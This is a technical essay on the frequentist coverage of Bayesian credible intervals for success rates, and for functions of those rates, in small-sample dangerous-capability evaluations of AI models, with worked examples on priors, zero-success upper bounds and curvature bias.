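# Do Bayesian credible intervals for quantities computed from dangerous-capability success rates have their stated coverage?

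## Trial counts, posteriors and the two meanings of a 95% interval

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or coaching a novice through laboratory work with viruses. In many of these tests, evaluators have the model attempt a task repeatedly and count its successes. Another batch of attempts would give a somewhat different count, so careful evaluators publish an interval alongside it, and some use Bayesian methods to compute that interval. Whether a Bayesian 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time depends on what the evaluator computes from the counts and on which of two meanings of "95%" the reader has in mind.

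### Trials and why there are few of them

A trial is one attempt at one task, scored as a success if the model does the dangerous thing and a failure if it doesn't. "The Last Ones", a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a success rate of 1 in 10 on the same test for the Chinese model Kimi K3, compared with 6 and 7 in 10 for the strongest models.

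Ten attempts at a task is a normal number. AISI reports that one run costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). But the total cost multiplies across tasks, models and token limits, and on hard tasks each further gain in success takes a far larger token budget. Expert time is scarcer than money. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and has few timings of human experts for them. Trials with human participants are the most laborious. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a wet-lab study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions, and nine of them finished the core sequence of tasks.

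When successes are rare, a small batch of trials often contains none. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a batch of 20 trials will contain no successes 82% of the time (0.99 to the power 20).

The standard model for such counts is the binomial. Write p for the success rate, the fixed and unknown probability that one trial succeeds. If every trial has the same p and no trial affects another, the probability of k successes in n trials is

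P(k | p) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets this up for AI agents, defining p for one task and one fixed configuration of model, software harness and environment. If any of these changes, p may change too. The statistical model also fails if one pools different tasks. For example, Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 0 of 41 attempts, but those attempts were on 41 different software vulnerabilities, each with its own success rate.

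### From a count to an interval

The textbook interval takes the observed share of successes and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With no successes the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a point, as if 20 failures had proved the task impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals for small evaluations partly for this reason. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the textbook formula rests.)

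A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over p that represents the analyst's beliefs before the trials. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiply that by the binomial probability of k successes in n trials and the powers simply add, so the posterior, the updated distribution, is again a Beta:

Beta(a, b) prior, k successes in n trials → Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

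Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. With this prior, 3 successes in 20 trials give a Beta(4, 18) posterior. Its mean is 4/22, or 18.2%, a little above the observed 15%, because the prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data.

A 95% credible interval is any of the many intervals that contain 95% of the posterior probability. The equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% on each side; for Beta(4, 18) it runs from 5.4% to 36.3%. The highest-density interval is the shortest, and here it runs from 4.1% to 34.0%, lower because the posterior has its long tail on the right. Intervals below are equal-tailed by default. They are convenient because applying an increasing function of p to the endpoints gives the equal-tailed interval for the transformed quantity, which does not generally work for highest-density intervals. With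 ten trials, either kind is very wide. The 3 successes in 10 on "The Last Ones" give an equal-tailed interval from 11% to 61%. AISI later reported 6 successes in 10 for a newer version of the same model, which gives 31% to 83%.

Researchers now use closed-form posteriors of this kind across AI evaluation. *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, by Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, applies a Bayesian analysis to how often models refuse harmful requests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the Beta update to outcomes with more than two grades.

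Evaluators often want something other than p itself. A functional, written g(p), is any single number computed from one or more success rates. To find its interval, one draws a value of p from the posterior, computes g, repeats this a few thousand times, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. For example, g could be the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Draws of 9%, 12% and 21% from Beta(4, 18) then become 61%, 72% and 91%, and the full set of draws gives an interval from 43% to 99%. With several independently tested rates, one draws from each posterior and combines the draws. Bowyer and colleagues do this, with 2,000 draws, for the odds ratio of two models.

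Four functionals matter most for dangerous capabilities:

- The ratio p₁/p₀ of success rates with and without AI help, commonly known as uplift. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gives a figure of 4.16 for the accuracy of novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.
- The product p₁p₂…pₘ, the chance that an attacker gets through every stage of a chain. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts.
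- The chance of at least one failure in m uses, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is now the rate of the bad outcome. CAISI takes this view of a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, asking whether at least one attack succeeded.
- The maximum of several rates, when an evaluator tries several methods and cares about the best. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a developer choosing the best of 8 models and 5 prompts on 30 test items.

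The recipe handles all four with a few lines of code. It never fails to return an interval, which is part of the difficulty.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose 1,000 teams each run 20 trials of the same model on the same task, where the true success rate is 1%, and compute the equal-tailed 95% interval from a uniform prior. About 818 teams see no successes and report an interval from 0.12% to 16.1%, which contains the true rate. The other 182 see at least one success, and their intervals all miss the true rate because even a single success gives an interval that starts at 1.2%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate about 82% of the time.

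That share is the coverage at p = 1%. In general, if L(k) and U(k) are the ends of the interval that an evaluator publishes after k successes, then

C(p) = the sum of P(k | p) over every k with L(k) ≤ p ≤ U(k).

For a functional, g(p) replaces p in the condition on the right. Coverage is a property of the procedure, as Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) stress in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters*, and it can vary with the unknown true value. A 95% confidence interval is constructed to guarantee coverage of at least 95% at every possible p. Twenty trials allow only 21 different intervals, so C(p) jumps each time p crosses an endpoint of one of them, and a method whose coverage never falls below 95% must exceed 95% for most values of p.

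If 21,000 teams each evaluated a different model, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,000 of them would see exactly 3 successes, because every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely under a uniform prior. About 950 of those 1,000 would have a model whose true rate lies between 5.4% and 36.3%, which is the 95% credible interval for 3 successes. The 95% is calculated with the count fixed and the true rate varying according to the prior, whereas coverage is calculated with the true rate fixed and the count varying.

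The two claims agree on average. If the 21,000 teams are grouped by count, 95% of the intervals in each group contain the true value, so 95% do overall. If the same teams are grouped by true rate instead, the share in each group is C(p). Regrouping doesn't change the overall share, so C(p) averaged over the prior must be 95%.

The algebra is hardly longer. Let x stand for all the counts in an evaluation, p for all its success rates, π(p) for the prior and A(x) for the credible interval for g(p). Let m(x) be the probability of x averaged over the prior. Bayes' rule gives P(x | p) π(p) = m(x) π(p | x), and therefore

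∫ C(p) π(p) dp = ∫ Σₓ 1[g(p) ∈ A(x)] P(x | p) π(p) dp

= Σₓ m(x) ∫ 1[g(p) ∈ A(x)] π(p | x) dp

= Σₓ m(x) × 0.95 = 0.95,

where 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The inner integral in the second line is the posterior probability that g(p) lies in its interval, which is 0.95 by construction. Nothing in the argument depends on the form of g. A ratio, a product and a maximum all have exactly nominal prior-averaged coverage, provided that the true rates really come from the analyst's prior and that the model for the counts is right. Heinrich and colleagues prove the result for count data and extend it to several unknowns, and Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, give a proof in four lines. Simulation-based calibration, a standard check on Bayesian software, relies on the same identity.

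The identity also limits what a simulation can establish. In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues draw the true rates from the same uniform prior that they use for the analysis, and find that Bayesian intervals track the nominal level closely. The identity guarantees this result if the code is correct, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true rates come from a different distribution. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) tests such a mismatch with normal priors and finds that average coverage drifts from the nominal level. When the analyst's prior is more spread out than the true values, the drift is smaller and coverage is above the nominal level.

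### Where the average and the single case part company

Here is the coverage of the 95% equal-tailed interval for p itself, with 20 trials and a uniform prior, at seven true rates:

| True success rate | Counts whose interval contains it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 90.5% |
| 1% | 0 | 81.8% |
| 5% | 0 to 2 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 0 to 4 | 95.7% |
| 15% | 0 to 6 | 97.8% |
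| 50% | 6 to 14 | 95.9% |

The first row is correct. Even when all 20 trials fail, the interval starts at 0.12%, so a true rate of 0.1% lies outside every interval the method can produce. Missing all rates below 0.12% lowers average coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because a uniform prior gives them a total weight of 0.12%. But evaluators of rare catastrophic failures may care almost entirely about rates this low.

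Heinrich and colleagues call average coverage "of academic rather than practical interest" in their own problem, and warn that 95% credible intervals can have zero coverage at some true values. Harris and Breheny are more sympathetic to averaging, but their example also shows coverage varying with the true value. They take one normal measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal prior with the same standard deviation. Coverage of the 80% interval is 93% when the true value is at the centre of the prior, and 43% when it is two standard deviations away. They say uniform priors avoid this pattern, but the table shows that they don't for counts. It is therefore sensible for anyone testing a method to report worst-case coverage alongside the mean.

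For dangerous capabilities, it also matters whether an interval misses above or below the true value, which a coverage figure doesn't distinguish. An interval wholly above the true value overstates the danger and may lead to a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards. If the interval is wholly below, it understates the danger, and a developer may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

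At true rates of 5% and below, every interval in the table that misses the true rate lies above it. A different prior can reverse this. Suppose an analyst expects dangerous successes to be rare and adopts the prior Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%, but the model's true success rate is 40%. After 20 trials, the 95% interval reaches 40% only if the model succeeds at least ten times, which happens in 24% of evaluations. In the other 76%, the whole interval lies below the true rate. Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95%, and the misses at such high rates barely affect that average because the prior gives rates above 40% a total probability of less than one in ten thousand.

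## Intervals for a single success rate and for functions of it

Evaluators usually go on to convert the interval for the success rate p into intervals for other quantities, such as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts or the number of attempts an attacker should expect to need. Both quantities are strongly curved functions of p, but the curvature does not affect coverage when only one rate is involved. The converted interval has the same coverage as the equal-tailed interval for p.

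### Carrying an interval through a function

If g is increasing and [L, U] is an interval for p, then L ≤ p ≤ U exactly when g(L) ≤ g(p) ≤ g(U), so [g(L), g(U)] has the same coverage for g(p) as [L, U] has for p. The interval for g(p) also remains equal-tailed, because the posterior draws with p below L are the draws with g(p) below g(L). For example, with 20 trials, a uniform prior and a true success rate of 1%, the interval for p has 81.8% coverage. The interval for the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, whose true value is then 9.6%, has the same coverage.

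A decreasing function swaps the two ends of the interval. The expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p, so the interval for p from 3 successes in 20 trials, 5.4% to 36.3%, becomes roughly 3 to 18 attempts. Coverage is unchanged, but an interval that lies above the true p becomes one that lies below the true 1/p.

A function that rises and then falls lacks this protection. For example, the chance that two attempts at a task give different results is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 50%. An equal-tailed 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior above its upper end, so that end is always below 50%, and coverage at p = 50% is zero. The interval can miss by very little, as it does after 10 successes in 20 attempts, when its upper end is 49.998%.

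The argument also assumes that the analyst uses the same posterior for p and for g(p). A uniform prior on p is not uniform on g(p), so an analyst who chooses a new "neutral" prior for g(p) can get a very different answer. For example, an analyst might put a uniform prior on the chance of at least one success in 1,000 uses of a model. This is equivalent to a Beta(1, 1000) prior on p, which adds 999 imaginary failures to the uniform prior. After 20 real failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.29%, compared with 13.3% from a uniform prior on p. If the true rate is 1%, the analyst's bound is too low in practically every evaluation of this size.

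Highest-density intervals don't survive the conversion even when the posterior is the same, because density depends on the scale. Zero successes make this easy to work out. With a uniform prior, the posterior density after n failures is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest at p = 0 and falls from there. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives both kinds of interval from it:

Highest-density: 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

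Equal-tailed: 1 − 0.975^(1/(n + 1)) to 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

For n = 20, the highest-density interval for p runs from 0 to 13.3% and the equal-tailed interval from 0.12% to 16.1%. If g is the chance of at least one success in 100 uses, a change of variable gives it a density proportional to (1 − g)^(21/100 − 1). The exponent is negative, so the density rises towards g = 1, and the highest-density interval for g runs from 21.7% to 100%. This interval corresponds to all p above 0.24%, whereas the highest-density interval for p extends down to zero.

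If the true rate p is 0.2%, the true value of g is 18.1%. The equal-tailed interval contains the true values of both p and g in 96.1% of evaluations. The highest-density interval also contains the true p in 96.1% of evaluations, but it never contains the true g, although the data and the prior are the same.

### Why coverage jumps

Coverage for a single rate can differ from its stated level because the number of successes is a whole number. As the true rate rises, the probability of each count changes smoothly, but the set of counts whose intervals contain the true rate changes one count at a time, so coverage jumps. With 20 trials and a uniform prior, the interval after one success starts at 1.17%. If the true rate is just below 1.17%, only the interval for zero successes contains it, and coverage is 79%. If the true rate is just above 1.17%, the interval for one success also contains it,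 and coverage is 98%.

More trials move this dip closer to a true rate of zero but don't remove it. With 1,000 trials, it lies at a true rate of about 0.024%, and coverage there is still about 79%. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) also reports dips to about 80% under the uniform prior.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) is the standard study of these jumps. Much of it concerns the Wald interval, the usual textbook interval. With 100 trials, the Wald interval's coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. At a true rate of 50%, its coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. The worst example is a true rate of 0.5%, where coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. Textbooks usually advise trusting the interval once the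 expected numbers of successes and failures both exceed 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that this rule doesn't guarantee adequate coverage.

They compare it with several alternatives:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal-approximation test would not reject, with the standard error calculated at the rate under test instead of at the observed share.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.
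- The Jeffreys interval is the equal-tailed credible interval from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which has the effect of adding half a success and half a failure to the data. The prior density is highest near 0 and 1. Jeffreys's rule for constructing priors gives equivalent priors for p and g(p), so it avoids the trouble with 1,000 uses described above.

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack shows how much the choice matters at ordinary sample sizes. The Wald interval runs from −9% to 29%, Wilson from 2% to 40%, Jeffreys from 1% to 38%, the uniform prior from 2% to 41% and Clopper–Pearson from 0.3% to 45%. Apart from Wald, an evaluator would draw much the same conclusion from any of them. The differences in coverage are larger, as exact calculations for 20 trials show:

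| Method | Interval after 0 successes in 20 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% | Lowest coverage for true rates from 0.5% to 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 98% | 84% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 11.7% | 98% | 89% |
| Uniform prior | 0.12% to 16.1% | 82% | 79% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 98% | at least 95% |

The Jeffreys row follows Brown and colleagues in setting the lower end to zero when there are no successes. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 or fewer trials. The Jeffreys interval's coverage, averaged over all true rates, is very close to 95% even in small samples. Brown and colleagues reject the highest-density version, which is harder to compute and has worse coverage. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%.

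Some statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed. Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little, and that newer exact methods guarantee 95% coverage with intervals only slightly longer than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues replied that nearly all statistical models are approximate, so a 95% interval should have coverage close to 95%. They also said the exact intervals were up to 8% or 10% longer, which they did not consider negligible.

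For most scientific purposes their reply is reasonable. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation with no successes, guaranteeing coverage widens the interval only slightly, raising its upper end from 16.1% under the uniform prior to 16.8% under Clopper–Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues advise against Clopper–Pearson for language-model evaluations as too wide, and recommend Wilson or the uniform prior. However, their main simulations measure average coverage, which a dip confined to rates near 1% barely affects.

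The three Beta-based methods are closely related. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from a percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) to a percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The Jeffreys posterior, Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), lies halfway between these two distributions, so the Jeffreys interval is always inside the Clopper–Pearson one. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the uniform-prior interval as a Clopper–Pearson interval with shrinkage, because the prior's extra success and failure pull both ends inward.

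### An upper bound after no successes

When a model fails every trial, the evaluator mostly wants to know how high the success rate could still be. The natural summary is a one-sided 95% upper bound, with 5% of the posterior above it and nothing cut off below. After 0 successes in 20 trials the bounds are:

- Clopper–Pearson: 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%
- Uniform prior: 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%
- Jeffreys prior: about 9.1%

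Any upper bound U has its lowest coverage when the true rate is just above U. At low rates, only a count of zero then gives a bound below the true rate, and this happens with probability (1 − U)²⁰. That probability is 5% for Clopper–Pearson by construction, 5.8% for the uniform prior and 15% for Jeffreys, so coverage falls to about 94% with the uniform prior and 85% with Jeffreys. All of these misses understate the danger. If a model's true rate is 9.2%, about one evaluation in seven will have no successes, and the Jeffreys upper bound will then be 9.1%.

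The shortfall under Jeffreys doesn't go away with more trials. For large n the Jeffreys bound is about 1.92/n, and the chance of seeing no successes at that rate is e^(−1.92), or just under 15%. The uniform-prior bound approaches 3/n, known as the rule of three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and find that, of the common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with it.

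Physicists have found the same pattern in counts of rare events, which follow the Poisson distribution. *Expected Coverage of Bayesian Confidence Intervals* compares priors for the mean of such a count and finds that a flat prior gives upper limits with at least the stated coverage. A prior proportional to one over the square root of the mean, which is the Jeffreys prior when there is no background, tends to give upper limits that are too low.

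Jeffreys does badly here despite its good reputation. Cousins and colleagues (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, explain that for a single unknown it is the lowest-order matching prior, meaning that one-sided credible bounds approach their nominal coverage faster than under other priors as data accumulate. They add that this result needs care when the data are counts. It applies at a fixed true rate as trials accumulate, and after enough trials a model with any fixed positive rate will have produced some successes. The result is therefore least useful when the count is zero.

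### The lower end

Two-sided intervals have a different fault at zero successes. The equal-tailed interval excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior even though zero successes are no evidence against rates near zero, which is why an interval from 20 trials could never cover a true rate of 0.1%. After 0 successes in 1,000 trials, the uniform-prior interval starts at 1 − 0.975^(1/1001), or about 0.000025, so no interval from 1,000 trials can cover a true rate below one in 40,000.

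Kerman notes this zero coverage for rates below about 0.025/n. He says one can argue that such rates are negligibly small, but that a frequentist, who wants coverage at every true rate, shouldn't accept the argument. Such rates need not be negligible in deployment. Suppose the model will have 10,000 uses, each with the same success rate as the trials (real prompts differ in their rates). By the invariance argument, transforming the endpoints of the interval for p gives the equal-tailed interval for the chance of at least one success, which runs from 22% to nearly 100%. With 100,000 uses, it would start at 92%.

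An evaluator who has seen 1,000 failures and no successes would thus report a lower bound of 22% on the chance of a success over 10,000 uses. This bound comes almost entirely from the prior. If the true success rate is one in a million, the true chance is 1%, and the interval always excludes it. The error overstates the danger, unlike the error in the Jeffreys upper bound.

A one-sided upper bound fixes this because its interval runs from zero to U and contains every rate below U. With 20 trials and a uniform prior, the lowest possible U is 13.3%, so coverage is 100% for all true rates below that. The evaluator can no longer claim that the rate is at least some amount, but had no basis for that claim after seeing no successes. When the interval is converted to the probability of at least one success in 10,000 uses, it runs from 0 to nearly 100%. An interval that wide is useless for a decision,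 but the width is correct because an evaluator who has seen no successes in 1,000 trials can't distinguish a model that will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 uses from one that never will.

Evaluators who want to keep a two-sided interval can set its lower end to zero when there are no successes. With 20 trials, this raises coverage from zero to 98% when the true rate is 0.1%. It does not fix the dip in coverage just below a true rate of 1.17%, which occurs because the interval after one success starts too high. Brown and colleagues propose a modified Jeffreys interval that also starts at zero after one success and uses the Clopper–Pearson upper end after no successes. They acknowledge that these changes are ad hoc, but the changes remove the deep dips in coverage near the boundaries.

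A repair like this is hard to avoid if worst-case coverage matters. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) rejects any method whose 68% intervals have zero coverage at some combination of true rate and sample size. That rule excludes every equal-tailed Beta interval with an unmodified lower end.

The same fault occurs at the other extreme, when a model succeeds in every trial. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided uniform-prior upper bound is 99.8%, which excludes the true success rate of a model that never fails. The evaluator should report an upper end of 100% in that case.

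### The choice of prior at zero events

The uniform prior adds half a success and half a failure more than the Jeffreys prior. This makes little difference at 10 successes in 20 trials, where both intervals run from about 30% to 70%, but a large one at zero successes. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/22, or 4.5%, under the uniform prior and 2.4% under Jeffreys. After 1,000 failures, the interval for the chance of at least one success in 10,000 uses starts at 22% under the uniform prior, while an unmodified Jeffreys interval would start at 0.5%.

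Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, study the case of zero events. According to Kerman, they argue that priors with either parameter below 1, and especially close to 0, can put too much information into the posterior. This is because the density of a Beta(a, a) prior with a below 1 becomes infinite at p = 0. When every trial fails, the data also favour p = 0, so the prior reinforces the most extreme interpretation of them. As a goes to 0, every percentile of the posterior falls to 0, and a single failed trial would be enough to conclude that the task is impossible.

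Kerman sees the opposite fault in the uniform prior. After 1 success in 40 trials, it puts 73% of the posterior above the observed rate of 2.5%, while Jeffreys puts 57% there. His proposed prior, Beta(⅓, ⅓), puts 51% there, so it is more "neutral" in his sense. But after no successes, its 95% upper bound is only about 1.5/n, half the 3/n given by the rule of three. If the true rate were just above that bound, about 23% of evaluations would have no successes and give a bound that is too low.

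Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, take the conflict between these defaults as a reason to use real prior information. They also warn that a deliberately cautious bound can have the opposite effect when used in a later calculation, as in the 10,000-use example. With an informative prior, though, coverage depends on the quality of the prior information, and evaluators testing a new model for a new capability may have little such information.

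The model may also be unable to do the task at all, which no Beta prior allows for. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, revisit Jeffreys's suggestion of giving a rate of exactly zero its own prior probability. A simple version puts half the prior probability at zero and spreads the rest uniformly from 0 to 1. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the posterior probability that the rate is exactly zero is 21/22, or 95.5%, so the 95% upper bound is zero. If the true rate is 1%, 82% of 20-attempt evaluations will give that bound.

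The uniform prior is therefore a better default than the Jeffreys prior for an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be. Clopper–Pearson is safer still, and its bound is only about half a percentage point higher with 20 trials. For a two-sided interval at low rates, Jeffreys is the better choice, provided the lower end is set to zero when there are no successes.

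## Why a curved function of several rates separates credibility from coverage

An increasing function of a single success rate takes each value at exactly one rate, so a credible interval carried over from the rate to the function keeps its coverage. Uplift ratios and the chance of getting through a chain of stages combine two or more rates, so they lack this guarantee. For example, a product of 10% can come from rates of 20% and 50%, 25% and 40%, or infinitely many other pairs. These pairs form a curve in the plane of possible rates, and the curve's bend shifts credibility and coverage in opposite directions.

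### When the two meanings coincide

Suppose a continuous measurement y tends to be larger when an unknown θ is larger, and let F(y; θ) be the probability of a measurement no greater than y. After observing y₀, we can assign a number to the statement that θ exceeds t in two ways. The frequentist number is F(y₀; t). As a function of t, it is called the confidence distribution, and the t at which it equals 95% is a lower bound for θ with exactly 95% coverage. The Bayesian number is the posterior probability that θ exceeds t.

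Lindley proved in 1958 that the two agree for every possible measurement only if the model is a pure shift, y = θ + noise, perhaps after a change of scale for y and θ. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, derives this from a condition on the prior. Setting the two numbers equal for every t and differentiating gives

π(θ) = dy/dθ, evaluated at y = y₀ with F(y; θ) held fixed.

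The right-hand side is the sensitivity of the data to the parameter, or how far a measurement at a fixed percentile moves when θ changes slightly. If y = θ + z, where z is noise, the sensitivity is 1 and the flat prior is exactly right. If y is a waiting time with mean θ, then y = θz and the sensitivity is y₀/θ. The constant y₀ cancels when the posterior is normalised, so the prior 1/θ works for any data. Taking logarithms turns this model into a shift.

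In most models y₀ doesn't cancel, and a prior chosen before the trials can't depend on their result. Fraser's example is a normal measurement with mean θ and variance 1 + γθ²/2n, which changes slightly with the mean. Here n is the sample size and γ sets the strength of the effect. With a flat prior, n = 10, γ = 1 and θ = 1, a nominal 50% lower bound lies below the true value about 48% of the time. No fixed prior removes the error at every θ and every level.

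Counts can't satisfy the condition exactly because they move in whole steps, but they nearly satisfy it on a different scale. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, chooses a transformation that makes the sampling variance constant and puts a flat prior on the transformed parameter. For a success rate p, the transformation is 2 arcsin √p, and a flat prior on it is the Jeffreys prior on p. Several independently tested rates therefore behave, away from 0 and 1, roughly like normal means with known variances and flat priors. For such means, posterior probability and confidence agree for each mean alone and for any weighted sum of them.

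### One curved boundary

Fraser's next example has two normal measurements, y₁ and y₂, each with standard deviation 1, and flat priors on their means θ₁ and θ₂. The functional is the distance from the origin to the true point (θ₁, θ₂), ρ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²). The direction of the point is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the data but isn't of interest.

Suppose the observed point lies at distance 5 from the origin. The posterior for the true point is a round cloud centred there, so the posterior probability that ρ exceeds 5 is the share of the cloud outside a circle of radius 5 around the origin. A straight line through the cloud's centre would split it in half, but the circle curves towards the origin, so 54% of the cloud lies outside it. The confidence figure is the probability that the observed point would fall at distance 5 or less if the true point were at distance 5. This is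 the share of an identical cloud that lies inside the circle, 46%.

The bend has moved one number up by four percentage points and the other down by four. Fraser's *Rejoinder to "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011) explains that the two values generally move in opposite directions as the function becomes less linear, so the posterior's bias grows at twice the rate of the departure from linearity. In repeated samples with a true distance of 5, the posterior median falls below the true value about 42% of the time instead of 50%. Fraser plots the same comparison for lower bounds with stated coverage of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the actual coverage of all three is below the stated level at every true distance. If the boundary bends the other way, the posterior is too low instead of too high.

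This does not contradict the identity that average coverage equals the nominal level. A flat prior over the whole plane puts almost all its weight at very large distances, where a circle is nearly straight and the error vanishes.

For small errors there is a handy approximation. Suppose each mean has been measured with standard deviation σ. The posterior for a functional g is then too high by about

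σ × K / G posterior standard deviations,

where G is the length of g's gradient and K is the sum of its second derivatives in the directions along which g is momentarily constant. In the circle example K is 1/5 and both σ and G are 1, so the shift is 0.2 standard deviations, which reproduces the 42%. With a single mean there are no such directions, so K is zero. That is why curvature did no harm to functions of one rate.

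### Stein's example: small biases with the same sign

K is a sum over directions, and the number of directions grows with the number of unknowns. Charles Stein published the classic demonstration in 1959. In a version with 100 independent normal measurements xᵢ, each with standard deviation 1, the means μᵢ have flat priors and the functional is the sum of the squared means. Its true value is assumed to be 100, as it is when every mean equals 1.

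Measurement noise inflates each square, because the average of xᵢ² is μᵢ² + 1. The posterior variance adds another 1, so the posterior mean of μᵢ² given xᵢ is xᵢ² + 1. Each term's posterior mean is therefore too large by 2 on average. An unbiased estimate of μᵢ² would be xᵢ² − 1.

Over 100 terms the excess is 200, so the posterior centres near 300. In a typical sample its variance is 2 × (100 + 2 × 200) = 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 32. The true value is therefore more than six standard deviations below the centre. Random errors partly cancel when added, so the posterior's width grows only with the square root of the number of means, while the total of same-sign biases grows in proportion to the number of means.

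The failure appears with far fewer than 100 dimensions. The next table gives the exact coverage of the equal-tailed 95% interval for the sum of squares, with every true mean kept at 1.

| Number of means | True sum of squares | Posterior mean, averaged over samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 97.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 93% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 79% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 26% |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 1% |
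| 100 | 100 | 300 | practically zero |

In each row almost every miss, or every one, is an interval that lies wholly above the truth.

The chance that a model succeeds in both of two separate attempts at a randomly chosen task is the average of pᵢ² over the tasks, where pᵢ is its success rate on task i. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, the model's true success rate on each is 50%, and an evaluator runs ten trials per task with independent uniform priors. The true chance of two successes is 25%. The posterior for it centres on about 28.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval contains the true value in only about a quarter of evaluations. The uniform prior doesn't bias the estimate of any single rate here, because its mean is also 50%. About half of the excess comes from noise in the counts and half from the spread of each rate's posterior.

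The evaluator would see nothing wrong, because there are 1,000 trials in total, the interval is narrow, and the posterior for each task is sensible.

### The large-sample reassurance

Many statisticians treat credible intervals as approximate confidence intervals because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, states a version for a fixed number of unknowns. The posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate if the model is smooth, the data are informative about every unknown and distinguish distant values, and the prior density is continuous and positive at the true value. The normal distribution is centred on an efficient estimate, and its spread matches that estimate's sampling error. The coverage of an equal-tailed 95% interval therefore tends to 95%, and asymptotically no other method gives a shorter interval with that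 coverage.

Castillo also proves a version for functionals. Close to the true values, the functional must be nearly linear, with a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/√n. For m independent success rates with nᵢ trials each, the limiting posterior variance of g is then

g₁² p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + gₘ² pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of g with respect to pᵢ. This is also the sampling variance of the natural estimate.

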